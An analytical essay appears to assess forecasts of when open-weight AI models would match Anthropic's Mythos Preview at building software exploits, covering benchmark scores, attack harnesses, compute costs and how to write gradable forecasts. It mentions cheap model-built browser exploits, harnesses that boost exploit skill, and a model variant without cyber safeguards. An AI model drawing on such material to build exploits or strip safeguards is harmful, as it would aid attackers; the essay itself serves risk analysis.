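SC Media reported in the summer that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. If that period is counted from April, it runs from October 2026 to April 2027. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived", and they named GLM-5.3. By that judgement, the first open-weight model came sooner than the company had expected. But one model does not show that many companies have reached that level, and a company can develop a model without publishing its weights.

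Logan Graham, also of Anthropic, gave a range of six months to two years. That runs from October 2026 to April 2028, which is too wide to be of much help to someone deciding how fast to patch.

Z.ai's own forecast was also too slow. LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model* (2026) reports that the company, under chief executive Zhang Peng, signalled in June that Chinese developers would have Mythos-class models within six to nine months, or between December 2026 and March 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in ten weeks. The source is weak, since LatestLY used AI tools to compile the article and rates it three out of five on its own trust scale.

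foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought one to two years "more realistic" for open-weight models than the usual few months. The grades for all four depend on what counts as arrival:

| Forecast | Window | If near parity on ExploitBench counts | If Mythos Preview's average on the range counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in SC Media | October 2026–April 2027 | At least a month too slow | Undecided |
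| Graham | October 2026–April 2028 | At least a month too slow | Undecided |
| Z.ai, in LatestLY | December 2026–March 2027 | Nearly four months too slow | Undecided |
| foxphilip | April 2027–April 2028 | At least seven months too slow | Undecided |

All four forecasts expected open models to improve at exploit building more slowly than they did, but these errors aren't independent, because they all depend on one model from Z.ai. Without that model, the best open-weight ExploitBench score in September would have been Kimi K3's 32%, and the same forecasts would have looked reasonable or even too fast.

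People also disagreed about whether open models had already caught up. Uren (2026) wrote on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had already closed the gap. Soon afterwards, Semgrep's Drew Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits, and ExploitBench scores from the time support him.

#### The 85% forecast

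Citizen Hacker gave an 85% probability that open models would reach full parity with Mythos Preview before the end of 2026. Full parity means reaching its scores on three tests: 94.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 77.8% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro and 83.1% on CyberGym. The parity date is when open models reach the last of these scores.

The forecast covers any model the public can use, including closed ones sold through an API, so it is easier to meet than a forecast about open weights. GLM-5.3 met the CyberGym threshold in August. On the other two tests, open-weight models were still some way below the thresholds in June, when GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's tests and 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, according to LatestLY. A newer open-weight model or a closed one could still settle the question by 31 December.

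Either result would be weak evidence of whether 85% was a good estimate. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Citizen Hacker will score about 0.02 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, but a forecaster needs dozens of questions before the average score is a good measure of skill.

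Citizen Hacker justifies including science questions by citing Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from better general reasoning, not specialised training. That justification is now weaker, because Z.ai came close to the same exploit-building skill partly through specialised training on a base model it already had. A forecast of when open models will catch up in general reasoning can therefore warn of cyberattacks too late.

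#### Fable-level models

LatestLY also quotes two predictions about when China would match Claude Fable. Elon Musk said "Maybe Q1", meaning early 2027, and the X user Teortaxes suggested November or December 2026. Teortaxes was right on the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored 55 against 53 for Fable 5.1. Neither prediction has come true for exploit building. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards, scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, far above GLM-5.3.

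### After a sudden jump

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (July 2026) explained why this target was so hard to forecast. The lags of four to seven months measured for GLM-5.2 came from comparisons with closed models released before the April jump, so they provide little evidence of how long open-weight developers need to match a level that the best closed models reached in a single jump.

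Because Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend, the old lag gives two plausible forecasts. If open-weight developers can make a similar jump, they would match it after the usual four to seven months, between August and November 2026. If they only keep up their earlier pace, they must also make up the roughly seven months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, which moves the forecast to between March and June 2027. Z.ai's near match on ExploitBench in August fits the earlier forecast, while the range results from July fit either.

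Whether there was a jump depends on the test. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* notes that Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what a log-odds trend predicted on CTI-REALM-50, a Microsoft cyber benchmark. Past lags should therefore predict when open models catch up on that test as well as they usually do. In reply to similar doubts, Epoch AI says that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, so they could hide a large difference in the ability to build exploits. That objection may not apply to CTI-REALM-50, which Point Estimate describes as unsaturated.

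Trends in closed models' abilities are too unstable to make the calculation reliable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it estimated 4.7 months. A model that can handle tasks four times as long is 16 months away on the first estimate and just over nine on the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

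### What comes with the weights

A forecast may correctly predict when a model's weights will be released but not when people will be able to use its capabilities. In April, Lambert argued in Interconnects that reproducing Mythos Preview would take the weights, the computing power to run them, and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working on a task. He guessed that a model with eight trillion parameters would need on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $10,000 a day in total.

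The computing barrier turned out to be lower than in Lambert's example, at least for exploits, though he had presented his numbers only as rough illustrations. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many parameters as the model in his example, and its Firefox exploits cost only about $1,000 each in computing. Ament, Edelman and Barry explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that loading a malicious page was enough to let the attacker read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords.

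The harness can speed up the arrival of a capability as well as delay it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 13 and ranked it 15th of 18 models. With an attack harness, the model closed a gap of 67 points and rivalled Mythos. An open-weight model with good software might therefore do Mythos-level work before its benchmark scores reach that level. Booz Allen suspects that such combinations exist but hasn't tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses.

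The hosting company can also change the result. Infosecurity Magazine reports that A Security had to run DeepSeek V4.1-Flash through a single provider in its November test because earlier runs through another provider had often fallen back to a substitute.

Lambert forecast that open models would reach an ability 6 to 18 months after it first exists inside a closed laboratory. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, GLM-5.3's weights came out a little over six months later, within his range. The gap is less than five months if counted from the April announcement, and his forecast would then seem too slow.

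### Writing a forecast that someone can grade

Anyone grading the forecast "Open models will reach Mythos level within a year" would have to make almost every important choice about what it means. A better forecast might be that by 30 June 2027, an open-weight model from any developer will achieve arbitrary code execution on at least 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. CAISI, AISI or the benchmark's creators would run the test, using the benchmark's standard software and at most $100 of computing per flaw.

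The threshold of 20 comes from the strongest US models' average in July. A count of finished exploits is better than a percentage because a model can reach many of ExploitBench's milestones without completing an attack. If a near match is good enough, the forecast should specify the allowed gap. It should also include the version of any model used as a target, as Epoch AI does when it labels its score "Mythos Preview (April)".

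A forecast needs a specific dollar budget because cheap models can make many more attempts for the same money. A forecaster concerned about criminals might allow $100 per flaw, while one concerned about governments could allow far more and would expect open models to reach the given level sooner.

Forecasts also need a rule for what counts as a model's arrival date. Z.ai, for example, announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the full weights. A forecast about open weights should use the date the weights could first be downloaded, even if the developer promised them earlier.

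"Any developer" makes the forecast much safer than naming Z.ai or DeepSeek. If one publisher is likely to arrive first, the forecaster can estimate separately what happens if it publishes and if it withholds:

P(arrival) = P(publish) × P(arrival if it publishes) + P(withhold) × P(arrival if it withholds)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader withholds its next model. An open model has a 90% chance of reaching the given level by the deadline if the leader makes its model public, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The combined forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. Splitting the forecast this way lets readers update it quickly when the leader announces its decision.

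The difference between the two conditional probabilities should depend on the deadline. Across open-weight releases in general, rivals typically matched a leading model after about ten weeks. If the deadline falls two weeks after the leader's expected release, the leader's decision to withhold its model could easily determine whether an open model reaches the level in time. If the deadline falls six months after that date, withholding should matter much less, unless a government rule also stops rivals from releasing theirs.

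Forecasts also have to account for developers that publish a model's weights but withhold some of its capabilities. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November after reducing the model's offensive cyber skills, so a forecast that Moonshot would publish its best model could come true while a forecast about exploit building failed. A forecaster who expects more releases like this should lower the probability that open models reach a given level of the reduced skills, even if every leading developer keeps publishing.
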